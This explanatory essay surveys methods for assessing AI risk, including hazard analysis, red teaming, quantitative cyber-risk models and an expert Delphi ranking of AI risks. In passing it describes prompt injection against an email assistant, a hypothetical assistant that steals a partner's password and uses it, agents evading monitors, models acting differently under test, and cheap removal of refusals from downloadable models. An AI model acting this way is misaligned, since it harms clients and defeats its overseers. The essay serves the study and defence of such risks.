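Analysts trace causal paths forwards from what a system can do and backwards from possible harms. Going forwards, they might start with the ability to imitate a client's writing. A letter in the client's style could persuade an accountant to change a bank account number, and the client's refund would then go to a thief. Going backwards, they would start with the loss of clients' money and ask what would have to happen just before it. One possibility is that a client pays a false bill because it came from the firm's real address. This path leads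 back to the system's permission to send mail and doesn't require it to imitate anyone.

Working from both ends also makes long paths easier to trace. Suppose a path has six steps and each step could lead to, or follow from, ten others. An analyst working only forwards would face a million possible paths. An analyst who traces three steps from each end gets 1,000 partial paths in each direction and can look for places where they meet.

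Analysts also look for bottlenecks, which are aspects that a harmful path requires. If several harmful paths depend on permission to send mail from the firm's address, restricting that permission blocks all of them.

The four kinds of aspect describe the system rather than known accidents, so an analyst can combine them into an accident that nobody has recorded. They still form a list, though, and someone has to think of each step. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Twenty aspects make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore speak of sampling the possible hazards, and say that no current method can completely guarantee safety.

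### Red teams and pre-mortems

A red team attacks a working system or otherwise tries to make it misbehave. The team needs access to the system and a rule for what counts as a failure. It produces examples that others can try to reproduce, which are stronger evidence than a data flow diagram. When Microsoft's red team attacked an email assistant, it found that a harmless-looking instruction to check the assistant's memory made the attack much more effective. A diagram could have shown that the memory influences replies, but not that this instruction would have such an effect.

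Red teaming reveals only the problems that testers manage to provoke, so Wisakanto and colleagues include it among the methods that can miss other risks, some of which could be catastrophic. Automated testing doesn't necessarily solve this. For example, *STRIDE-AI* recommends a program that tries known jailbreaks on a model, which works well for checking known weaknesses but is unlikely to uncover new ones.

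In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out how it came about. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published one in October 2026 about a major terrorist attack carried out with the help of AI. Stephen Casper, one of them, described it in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. The researchers counted an attack as major if it caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds taken from laws on advanced AI. They wanted to help prevent an attack, or at least to make the discussion better informed if one happened.

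Casper considers it fairly predictable that the attack would involve biology, chemistry or computer systems, and that the attackers would use either a company's poorly protected model or one that anyone can download. A company that controls access to its model can filter requests and watch for suspicious users, but it loses this control once people have their own copies. Casper says that training a downloaded model to stop refusing harmful requests costs a few thousand dollars at most, and that about 15,000 models altered in this way are available on Hugging Face.

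This makes a useful case for looking beyond the best-protected companies, but it is more a study of routes to a familiar danger than a discovery of new ones. Companies and government institutes already test for biological, chemical and cyber risks.

A broader starting point can reveal more unexpected risks. The accounting firm's partners could imagine that the firm has closed within a year, and each write down a reason before they discuss it. Someone might write that the assistant was unavailable for a month and nobody remembered how to do its work. People studying a diagram of the working assistant may not think of that reason.

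### Can fixed questions cover an open-ended system?

Jackson and colleagues object to classical safety methods because nobody can list an AI system's possible failures in advance. The same objection applies to these methods. Wisakanto and colleagues add that nobody can easily divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as engineers do with a power grid. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never considered.

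The assistant that stole a partner's password is a good test of this objection. In the firm's control structure, the command to approve large payments goes from the partner to the payment system, and no arrow runs from the assistant to the payment system. Each command can be unsafe in four ways, so if the diagram contains ten commands, the analysts have 40 questions to answer. They can prove that they answered all 40 and still never consider that the assistant might log in as the partner. STPA can therefore help them check every command in the diagram, but they can still miss actions that the diagram doesn't show.

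One response is to make the system less open-ended. Doshi and colleagues recommend agents for specific tasks, because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for an agent that does everything. Their calendar agent has only three tools, for listing events, changing them and sending email. If software outside the model actually blocks everything else, analysts can examine every kind of action the agent could take. An assistant restricted in this way would be less useful to the firm, and the text of its emails would still be open-ended. But it couldn't reach the payment system's login page to use the password there.

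For products with no single task, *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) suggests limiting the analysis to a specific activity. The paper applies STPA to a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump and image generators. "Using the image generator" was too vague to analyse, but "making and sharing a storyboard" was specific enough because people control the prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish.

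When STPA is adapted for AI, analysts also look for components whose roles change. Ordinary STPA usually treats a component's role as fixed, but a warning system that only advises doctors begins to control them if the hospital requires them to follow it. Analysts also look for scenarios in which retraining, updates or new uses change what a system can do faster than people change the safeguards. These changes make STPA fit AI better, but someone still has to notice a new use and repeat the analysis.

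Carlucci and colleagues had to adapt FRAM too, because it assumes that technology varies little, and AI agents vary a lot. They kept its other assumption, that people and systems are doing their best. An agent that deliberately evades its monitors would violate that assumption.

Aspect-oriented analysis is the most direct way to find the stolen-password risk, because it doesn't require an arrow between the assistant and the payment system. Analysts could combine the ability to search old mail, the knowledge that mail sometimes contains passwords, and access to a web browser. They might not reach this combination among the great many possible ones, but the method doesn't exclude it.

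A firm can roughly estimate how many hazards its analysts have missed by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones.

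The estimate becomes much worse if both teams rely on the same language model, because they could produce nearly identical lists and wrongly conclude that they had found almost everything. Mylius expects language models to do more of this work, since STPA divides it into small, documented tasks, and *ASTRIDE* already uses AI to read diagrams and identify threats. These tools also bring their own risks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to AI tools for hazard analysis and finds, among other hazards, that a doctored system description could steer the analysis.

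Once the assistant is running, the firm can also compare its logs with the diagrams. For example, the logs might show a login to the payment system from the assistant's computer, which no arrow in the diagrams represents. The analysts could then add an arrow and ask what else the assistant might do in that system.

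## How are the likelihood and severity of AI risks estimated?

After listing the hazards, the accounting firm still has to estimate how much each one matters. For common mistakes, it can count past cases. If the email assistant sent six replies to the wrong client last year, it will probably send about as many this year unless something changes. But the firm can't count events that have never happened, which include most of the worst ones. Nuclear engineers had the same problem, and much of the work on estimating AI risk borrows from their solution.

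### Fault trees and event trees

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate how likely a complex system is to fail catastrophically. Serious reactor accidents were too rare to estimate their probability from past cases, but there were records of smaller failures, such as a pump that won't start. The analysts therefore broke an accident down into smaller events, gave each one a probability and combined the probabilities.

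A fault tree works back from an unwanted event, as an attack tree does, but it also covers accidents and gives each branch a probability. Suppose the firm wants to know how likely it is to lose a client's file for good in the next year. Two things must both happen:

- The copy on the shared drive disappears, either because the assistant deletes it and nobody notices in time (0.04) or because the disk fails (0.01).
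- The backup doesn't work (0.02).

If the events are independent, meaning that none of them makes another more or less likely, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen. When any one of them is enough, the analyst multiplies the probabilities that each does not happen and subtracts the result from 1. The copy on the drive disappears with probability 1 − (0.96 × 0.99), or about 0.05, and the firm loses the file for good with probability 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, an estimate derived from the probabilities of three more common events.

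An event tree works forwards from a single event. Suppose the assistant has just deleted a file. There is a 90% chance that somebody notices the same day and restores it within minutes. If nobody does, there is a 98% chance that the backup works and the firm loses a day's work. In the remaining 0.2% of all cases, the file is gone and the firm may have to compensate the client. Each path gives one of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets of a scenario, a probability and an amount of damage.

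Estimates of how often a system will fail are less reliable when its parts keep changing. A disk will probably fail about as often next year as last year, but an estimate for an AI assistant may be wrong after the vendor's next update. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing AI risk to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Where data are scarce, they ask assessors to choose a broad probability band, such as between one in 1,000 and one in 100, and to record their evidence and assumptions.

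### Frequency, vulnerability and loss

Security analysts use Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which splits cyber risk into how often someone attempts an attack, how likely the attempt is to succeed, and how large the loss would be. In FAIR, "vulnerability" means the probability that an attempt succeeds, rather than a weakness. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) describes a shorter version with two factors, the frequency of losses and their probable size. Analysts can enter a range of values for each factor instead of a single figure.

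The method needs a record of how often failures occur. Huwyler points out that vulnerability databases such as CVE don't track how often AI systems state falsehoods or produce biased results. Jackson and colleagues write that analysts can't use FAIR and similar frameworks to trace how a particular AI capability makes a particular attack possible. For example, an analyst could use FAIR to estimate a firm's losses from fraud, but not how a new language model would change those losses.

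### From test scores to expected damage

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that researchers often develop scenarios and numerical estimates separately. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, combine the two in six steps:

1. They choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. For cyberattacks this gave 560 combinations, from which they kept a few that were realistic, mostly common in the past, and likely to change with AI.
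2. They divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They then split the probability into the steps of the attack.
3. They estimate a baseline, which is the risk without AI, from past rates and case studies, and ask an expert to check it. To test one reviewer, they falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three.
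4. They choose measurable signs of what an AI system can do. They mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. They ask experts to estimate the uplift, which is the increase that comes from using AI. The experts suppose that a certain benchmark task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, and estimate how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete a given step. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, discuss their answers and revise them.
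6. They turn each expert's best guess and range into a probability distribution and run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each factor from its distribution, calculates the annual damage and repeats this many times. The results show how likely the damage is to exceed any given amount.

For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attempts, Murray and colleagues use a distribution with this average:

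average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose an expert thinks criminals will most likely send accounting firms 50 emails with hidden instructions next year, but that the number could be anywhere from 20 to 380. The average is (20 + 200 + 380) / 6 = 100. To steal files, an email must get past the firm's filter (0.5), the assistant must follow the instruction (0.4), and the files must leave without anyone stopping them (0.1). The expected number of thefts is:

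100 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2

Now suppose AI helps the criminals to write twice as many emails and to disguise the outgoing files, which doubles the last probability:

200 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 8

Each of the two changes doubled one factor, so together they quadrupled the number of thefts. A test of only the model's ability to disguise files would have missed half of the effect. The calculation also shows that a defence matters most at the last step, where AI could multiply thefts by ten. Getting every email past the filter would at most double them, because the probability of that step can only rise from 0.5 to 1.

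The average damage per theft is harder to estimate when a few thefts cost far more than the rest. If 99 thefts in 100 cost $10,000 each and the other costs $10 million, the average is about $110,000. An expert who pictures an ordinary theft would estimate $10,000, about one-eleventh of the average. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably understates risks of this kind and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

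### Why independence matters

Multiplying the average success rates of an attack's steps can give a badly wrong estimate of how often the whole attack succeeds, because an attacker who is good at one step is often good at the others. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 90% of the time, while the rest succeed at each step 10% of the time. Each step succeeds 50% of the time on average, so multiplying the averages gives 25% for both steps. But the skilled attackers succeed at both steps 81% of the time and the others 1% of the time, so the correct average is 41%. With ten such steps, the correct answer is about 17%, but multiplying the averages gives 0.1%. Dividing an attack into finer steps can therefore make the estimate worse.

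The same problem affects safeguards. In the fault tree for the lost file, the backup fails independently of the assistant. But if the assistant can also delete backups, it might delete both copies after misunderstanding one request. If it always deleted the backup along with the file, the probability of losing the file permanently would be about one in 25 instead of one in 1,000.

AI capabilities tend to rise together. For example, Jackson and colleagues say that a model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. They say most current risk models still treat risk factors as independent, partly because modelling the dependencies takes so much work. Five factors form ten pairs that might be related, and ten factors form 45.

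Murray and colleagues partly address the problem by asking experts to estimate each step assuming that the attacker has completed the one before. In the example, an attacker who has completed the first step is 90% likely to be skilled, so the second step has an 82% chance of success, and the chance of completing both is 0.5 × 0.82, which gives the correct 41%. But few people could make that adjustment accurately in their heads. The team also doesn't model the link between the probability of success and the number of attackers, although more people would presumably attempt an attack that was more likely to succeed.

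### Nine cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a companion study, applied the method to nine kinds of attack. It rated attackers from level 1 (hobbyists) to level 5 (the most capable states).

| Attacker's level | Attack | Expected harm with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and fraud through business email | Higher, with the largest rise |
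| 2 | Data theft using bought passwords | Higher |
| 2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| 3 | Flooding a website with traffic | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against small companies | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against large companies | Lower |
| 4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Higher |
| 4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Higher |
| 5 | Espionage | Lower |

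The team measured AI capability with two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The team defined "state of the art" by one system that solved 55% of Cybench and another that solved 12.5% of BountyBench. They estimated that harm would be significantly higher still if AI could reliably solve every task.

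None of the four factors explained most of the rise across the nine scenarios. AI seemed to increase the number of attacks in some, and their chance of success or the damage they caused in others. AI also didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Successful ransomware attacks rose sharply against small companies but only modestly against large ones. The study therefore gives no clear sign that ransomware gangs would use AI to move on to larger victims.

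Human experts supplied the estimates behind these findings for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who took part each had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented experts.

For the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts'. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. After the team combined all the factors, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. One human expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was only a third of it.

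The two results in which AI reduced the expected harm deserve particular caution. The simulated experts argued that current tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. However, they also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline. With the earlier baseline for the number of attempts (a most likely value of 50, a range from 20 to 380 and an average of 100), a simulated expert who thinks AI helps attackers might raise the most likely value to 60 but give a range from 40 to 80. The average number of attempts would then fall to 60, even though the expert meant to raise it.

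Murray and colleagues also assumed that attackers could get round every safeguard on the AI system, and they didn't model how defenders would respond. Both choices raise the estimate of harm, while leaving out entirely new kinds of attack lowers it. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions and offer them as a starting point for criticism.

Researchers have measured uplift in other ways. Murray and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez and colleagues on how far AI reduces the cost of the most expensive steps in a cyberattack. They also cite estimates by Luca Righetti and John Halstead that start from a hypothetical result. One example is how much more likely a lone attacker would be to start an epidemic if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. The estimate still depends on judgement, but an experiment with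 students could test whether AI has that effect on their abilities.

### Networks and thresholds

A developer deciding whether to release a model may need to know only whether the risk has passed an agreed limit. Aviation regulators state such limits in numbers. According to Murray and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours (about 114,000 years of continuous flight).

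AI companies' limits are vaguer. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, collected companies' published limits for cyberattacks. Microsoft's limit refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers with little or moderate skill. The developer Magic gives some numbers, such as a tenfold fall in the cost of finding certain software flaws, but also refers to "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. Careful people could disagree about whether a model had passed either company's limit.

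Jackson and colleagues propose setting such limits with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and arrows show which nodes influence which others. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes pointing to it. The network can include defences as well as attacks, and analysts can update it when new evidence arrives.

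Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a new model can write phishing emails that fool trained staff. If it can, 30% of its emails will work, and if not, only 5% will. The overall probability that an email works is (0.2 × 0.3) + (0.8 × 0.05) = 10%. A red team then tests the model. The analysts expect a capable model to pass the test 80% of the time and an incapable one to pass by luck 10% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it is capable becomes:

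(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67

The probability that an email works rises to (0.67 × 0.3) + (0.33 × 0.05), or about 22%. If the developer had agreed to pause the release at 20%, this test result would trigger the pause. Anyone could see which figure had changed and by how much, and a critic who thought an incapable model would pass the test more often could redo the calculation with a higher pass rate.

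Murray and colleagues also represent their scenarios as Bayesian networks, but their networks mainly follow the steps of one attack and end in an estimate of annual damage. This suits a company deciding which step to defend. Jackson and colleagues want to represent the wider set of conditions that determine whether a threat passes a limit, an approach better suited to a regulator deciding when to act.

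Standard Bayesian networks can't contain loops, which is a serious limitation when attackers and defenders react to each other. For example, when more phishing emails work, firms train their staff, so fewer emails work and criminals change their methods. An analyst can represent this feedback by giving each month its own nodes, so that this month's attacks influence next month's training. Modelling a year then requires 12 copies of each node, with more links to estimate.

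The tables also grow quickly. A node with five yes-or-no influences needs probabilities for 32 combinations, and one with ten needs them for 1,024, more than any expert could estimate thoughtfully. Analysts can use shortcuts, such as the "noisy OR" rule that Murray and colleagues describe, which needs only the probability that each cause would produce the effect by itself. This reduces the 1,024 figures to ten, but it assumes that the causes act separately.

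### Where the numbers come from

Both approaches depend on the data that analysts put into them. Jackson and colleagues discussed the data sources with 22 experts at a workshop and found faults in every source.

Many benchmark results are available, but they measure capability rather than risk. A benchmark also stops being informative once the best systems solve nearly all of it. Developers may train a model in ways that raise its score, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Most benchmarks simplify conditions to make systems comparable, whereas real attackers face defenders who adapt.

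Incident reports describe real events, but they are incomplete, estimates of the damage vary widely between sources, and a report may not establish whether AI made any difference. Records of attacks without AI are becoming scarce, because criminals increasingly use AI in ways that outsiders can't see. Researchers may soon have no baseline for measuring AI's effect. They would then need experiments in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it, but nobody can run such an experiment on a real attack by a state.

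Experts can fill these gaps, but few people know both AI and the relevant kind of attack well, and even they need some data on which to base their judgement. Skilled general forecasters might replace them for some questions, although the workshop did not settle whether they could make estimates about a technical step in a cyberattack. Language models can also simulate experts cheaply and at any time. But a model that estimates the danger from language models may share their blind spots, and a more capable one might distort its answers on purpose. Policymakers may also distrust a model's estimates, even if they are accurate.

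Because any set of scenarios leaves some out, participants suggested that many current estimates may be lower bounds. A lower bound can be enough to show that a risk needs attention, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release.

Jackson and colleagues report growing agreement that the field should build several models of the same risk and compare them, as climate scientists do. For example, two models may produce estimates of $2 million and $20 million for a firm's annual damage from stolen client files, yet both may show that limiting its AI assistant's permissions would prevent more damage than training staff. The firm could act on that ranking without knowing which estimate is right. However, the shared ranking is weaker evidence if both models rely on the same sources.

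### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Critics object that a figure such as "$8.3 million a year" looks like a measurement but comes from multiplying guesses. The errors multiply too, so if each of five factors could be twice its estimate, the total could be 32 times its estimate. Some participants at the workshop doubted that detailed models were worth building with current data, because the extra detail could create a false sense of accuracy. A company might also prefer giving a precise figure just below a limit to admitting that it doesn't know.

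Murray and colleagues reply that vague estimates are no safer than numerical ones and are harder to check. If someone predicts that AI will "significantly" increase damage from cyberattacks, almost any outcome fits the prediction. If they predict a tenfold increase and recorded losses barely change, they have to revise their risk model. Published figures also help experts find exactly where they disagree. Huwyler adds that the usual alternative, a chart that rates risks as low, medium or high, has produced arbitrary and inconsistent results. Anyone who releases an AI model has already judged its risk acceptable, whether or not they wrote down a figure.

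This is a good reason to publish estimates with their ranges and assumptions, but a weaker reason to let a single figure decide whether a model is released. The broad bands that Wisakanto and colleagues use make estimates look less precise, but two close estimates, such as 0.9% and 1.1%, may fall into different bands. A developer could instead report the whole range and say in advance what it would do if only the upper part exceeded the limit.

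The reply also assumes that events will eventually show whether an estimate was right. That may be true for ransomware, which is common, but not for a catastrophe whose probability is estimated at one in 1,000 a year. Ten years without the catastrophe would be 99% likely if the estimate were correct and 99.9% likely if the true figure were one in 10,000, so that record would hardly help distinguish the two.

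Analysts can still check some of the steps. The accounting firm assumed that its staff and software would stop 90% of stolen files from leaving. It could test this by having the assistant try to send out 100 dummy files. If they stopped only 60, the last probability in the calculation would be 0.4 instead of 0.1, and the expected number of thefts would rise from two to eight, even if the criminals' AI had not improved.

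## Which risks do experts rank highest, and how far can the ranking be trusted?

A detailed risk model usually covers one kind of harm, so building one for each of the 24 subdomains in the MIT taxonomy would take years. Some subdomains, such as the loss of a shared sense of reality, also have no obvious steps whose probabilities an analyst could multiply. Asking many experts to rate the risks on the same scale is a quicker way to compare them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) did this with 272 experts from 37 countries, using the Delphi method.

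### How the study worked

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately and anonymously. Over several rounds, the organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons for them, without names, and each expert can revise their answers. The anonymity is meant to avoid problems that arise in face-to-face discussion, where junior people may defer to a famous professor and anyone who has stated a view aloud may be reluctant to change it.

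The method can remove disagreements that come from misunderstanding. One expert might rate fraud as mild because she is thinking of students who cheat on essays, while another rates it as severe because he is thinking of emptied bank accounts. After reading each other's reasons, they may find that they agree. If they still differ, they probably disagree about the risk itself. Agreement is weaker evidence, because people can also move towards a majority view that is wrong.

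Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause over the next five years. The scale covered ten areas of harm, three of which appear here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
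| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

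The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short and accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

### The leading risks

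These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Average severity | Probability of catastrophe, business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
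| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability of catastrophe above 10%. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

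The intervals show roughly how much the averages might change with a different group of similar experts, but not how far the whole panel could be from the truth. They are still wide enough to make the order doubtful. The top three risks have the same average severity to two decimal places, and the interval for false information extends below 10%, so another panel might not have counted it among the 18.

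Average severity also hides how the harm is distributed. A risk with equal chances of substantial and severe harm scores 3.5, the same as one with a 62.5% chance of catastrophe and otherwise negligible harm. The average has the same flaw as FMEA's risk priority number, because each level adds one point even though the harm may be a thousand times greater. This affects the published order. The experts gave AI systems that pursue their own goals about a 17% chance of causing catastrophe, compared with 12.8% for false information, yet only false information is in the top five.

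The order changed when the researchers asked every expert to pick up to three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their specialism. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and influence (22.1%). Overreliance on AI came eighth on this list but 20th by severity. The researchers suggest that experts may have chosen well-publicised risks outside their own field, or cared about harms that the severity scale didn't capture.

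The panel also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. It considered AI users and affected members of the public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. The experts agreed most on extreme ratings, partly because of how the scale works. If the median rating is 5 out of 5, at least half the experts must have chosen 5, the maximum, whereas a median of 3 leaves room to disagree in both directions.

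### How the categories shape the numbers

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities, such as deception or weapon design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong in both. The chance of a catastrophe in at least one of the two categories would be 21.5% if every weapons catastrophe also counted as a dangerous capabilities catastrophe, and 42.5% if no event could count as both. The panel's figures don't show where in that range the chance lies.

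The problem grows as more categories are combined. The study's announcement on GlobeNewswire (2026) warns against combining the figures because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. Treating the 18 risks as independent, with a 10% chance each, would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but the researchers never asked for that probability.

Some risks cause others. If weak regulation and a race between companies let a terrorist use AI to start an epidemic, an expert could count the deaths under governance failure, competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, or weapons. The participants handled such cases differently. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe deployment. Another rated lack of transparency low because its consequences belonged under other risks.

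How broadly a category is defined can also affect its rank. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both states that build autonomous weapons and lone criminals who use ordinary AI tools. If the taxonomy had listed these separately, experts could not sensibly have rated either one as more probable than the combined category, and both might have ranked lower.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

Experts could rate a harm as "catastrophic" because of either deaths or financial losses. The thresholds were a million deaths or $100 billion, which equates each death with $100,000. One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society was flourishing. Another thought that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, which would pass the threshold within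 the five years. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks therefore covers financial losses as well as deaths, so readers can't use it to work out the chance of a million deaths.

The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after a trial with six experts, because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. As a result, a loss of $50 billion doesn't fall under any level. They also doubt that the thresholds match in severity across areas of harm, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

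The baseline for measuring harm was also unclear. One participant asked whether to count all the harm in which AI plays a part, or only the harm beyond what would happen without it. Fraud was common long before language models, so an expert who counts every AI-assisted scam will give a much higher figure than one who counts only the harm AI adds.

None of the scale's ten areas covered harm to AI systems, so the researchers told experts to adapt the human rights column when rating the risk to AI welfare. Several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question, and the researchers left this risk out of their main charts.

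### Who answered, and who changed their minds

Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The researchers invited people from their own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and let experts volunteer. They could calculate a response rate only for the database and the nominations, where 163 of 826 people (20%) completed the survey. Those who took part may have been more worried about AI than those who did not.

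Experts also chose which risks they knew enough about to rate. This kept out uninformed guesses, but people who specialise in a danger may take it more seriously than others. It also left some risks with few raters. Environmental harm, one of the five risks still above 10% with mitigations, had only 34, compared with 163 for lack of transparency. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and 68% were men.

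Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. The 58 who dropped out would distort the averages only if their views differed from those of the experts who stayed. In later rounds, the software filled in each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

Some people did revise their estimates. One raised theirs for competitive dynamics after reading the comments and concluding that quite severe harms could be traced back to competition. Someone else read the majority's case for holding governance bodies responsible for fraud but rejected it, arguing that judges aren't responsible for the crimes they try.

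After three rounds, the experts still differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and power centralisation. An average can hide such a split. If half a panel says 3% and the other half says 40%, the average is 21.5%, although no one on the panel gave an estimate close to that.

### Why forecasters give lower figures

Participants in forecasting tournaments usually estimate the chance of a defined outcome rather than a category of risk. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2023, they estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that killed about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues put the estimates from such tournaments at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Their own panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities is at least 60 times as high.

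Most of this gap need not reflect disagreement. The tournament's threshold was 800 times as many deaths as the study's, and a financial crash that killed nobody would not have counted. A person could, without contradiction, give a 20% chance to a loss of $100 billion and a 0.1% chance to the deaths of 800 million people. The tournament's results are also three years older than the study's, and AI systems have become far more capable since.

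The choice of respondents may explain some of the gap. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record of prediction. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because they doubted that generalists could tell 24 technical risks apart, and they accept that this choice may have made the probabilities less accurate. However, a good record on ordinary questions is only indirect evidence that a forecaster can judge the probability of catastrophes that have never happened.

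The researchers describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude", and cite a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. This is a loose check, because estimates of 2% and 20% would agree by that standard, and the Metaculus question requires only a thousandth as many deaths as the researchers' own.

Another advantage of outcome questions is that somebody can eventually score them. If AI causes $100 billion of damage by 2030, investigators may be able to establish the total, but they would still have to argue about whether competitive dynamics, governance failure or both caused it. It will therefore be hard to tell which of the panel's 24 estimates were good.

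### What the ranking is good for

Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the study, said in the announcement on GlobeNewswire that people would consider risks of this size intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year. But those industries can base their estimates partly on records of component failures, whereas the panel's figures summarise its members' beliefs. The researchers treat 10% as a reference point for comparing risks, and say that small changes to the scale could move individual risks above or below it.

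The case for taking the leading risks seriously doesn't depend on that line. Even if the panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities were ten times too high, the chance of catastrophe within five years would still be about 2%, which is high enough to justify careful study and preparation. The ranking is much less useful for choosing between risks whose scores differ by a few hundredths of a point.

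The ranking is also a poor guide to where money would do most good, because the experts didn't rate the cost or effectiveness of measures. If a government could spend the same amount to cut the risk of one catastrophe from 20% to 19% or of an equally bad one from 8% to 4%, it should choose the second, even though it ranks lower. Comparing the experts' estimates with and without mitigations gives only a hint of where spending would help most. The estimate for competitive dynamics was about 10 points lower with mitigations, which may mean that experts thought this risk easy to reduce, or only that their estimate was higher to begin with.

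MIT's project web page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, draws three policy conclusions: stronger controls, enforceable rules for developers, and international coordination. The panel's views on responsibility lend some support to enforceable rules. The page presents all three as implications that "experts point to", but the survey didn't test whether any of these policies would work.

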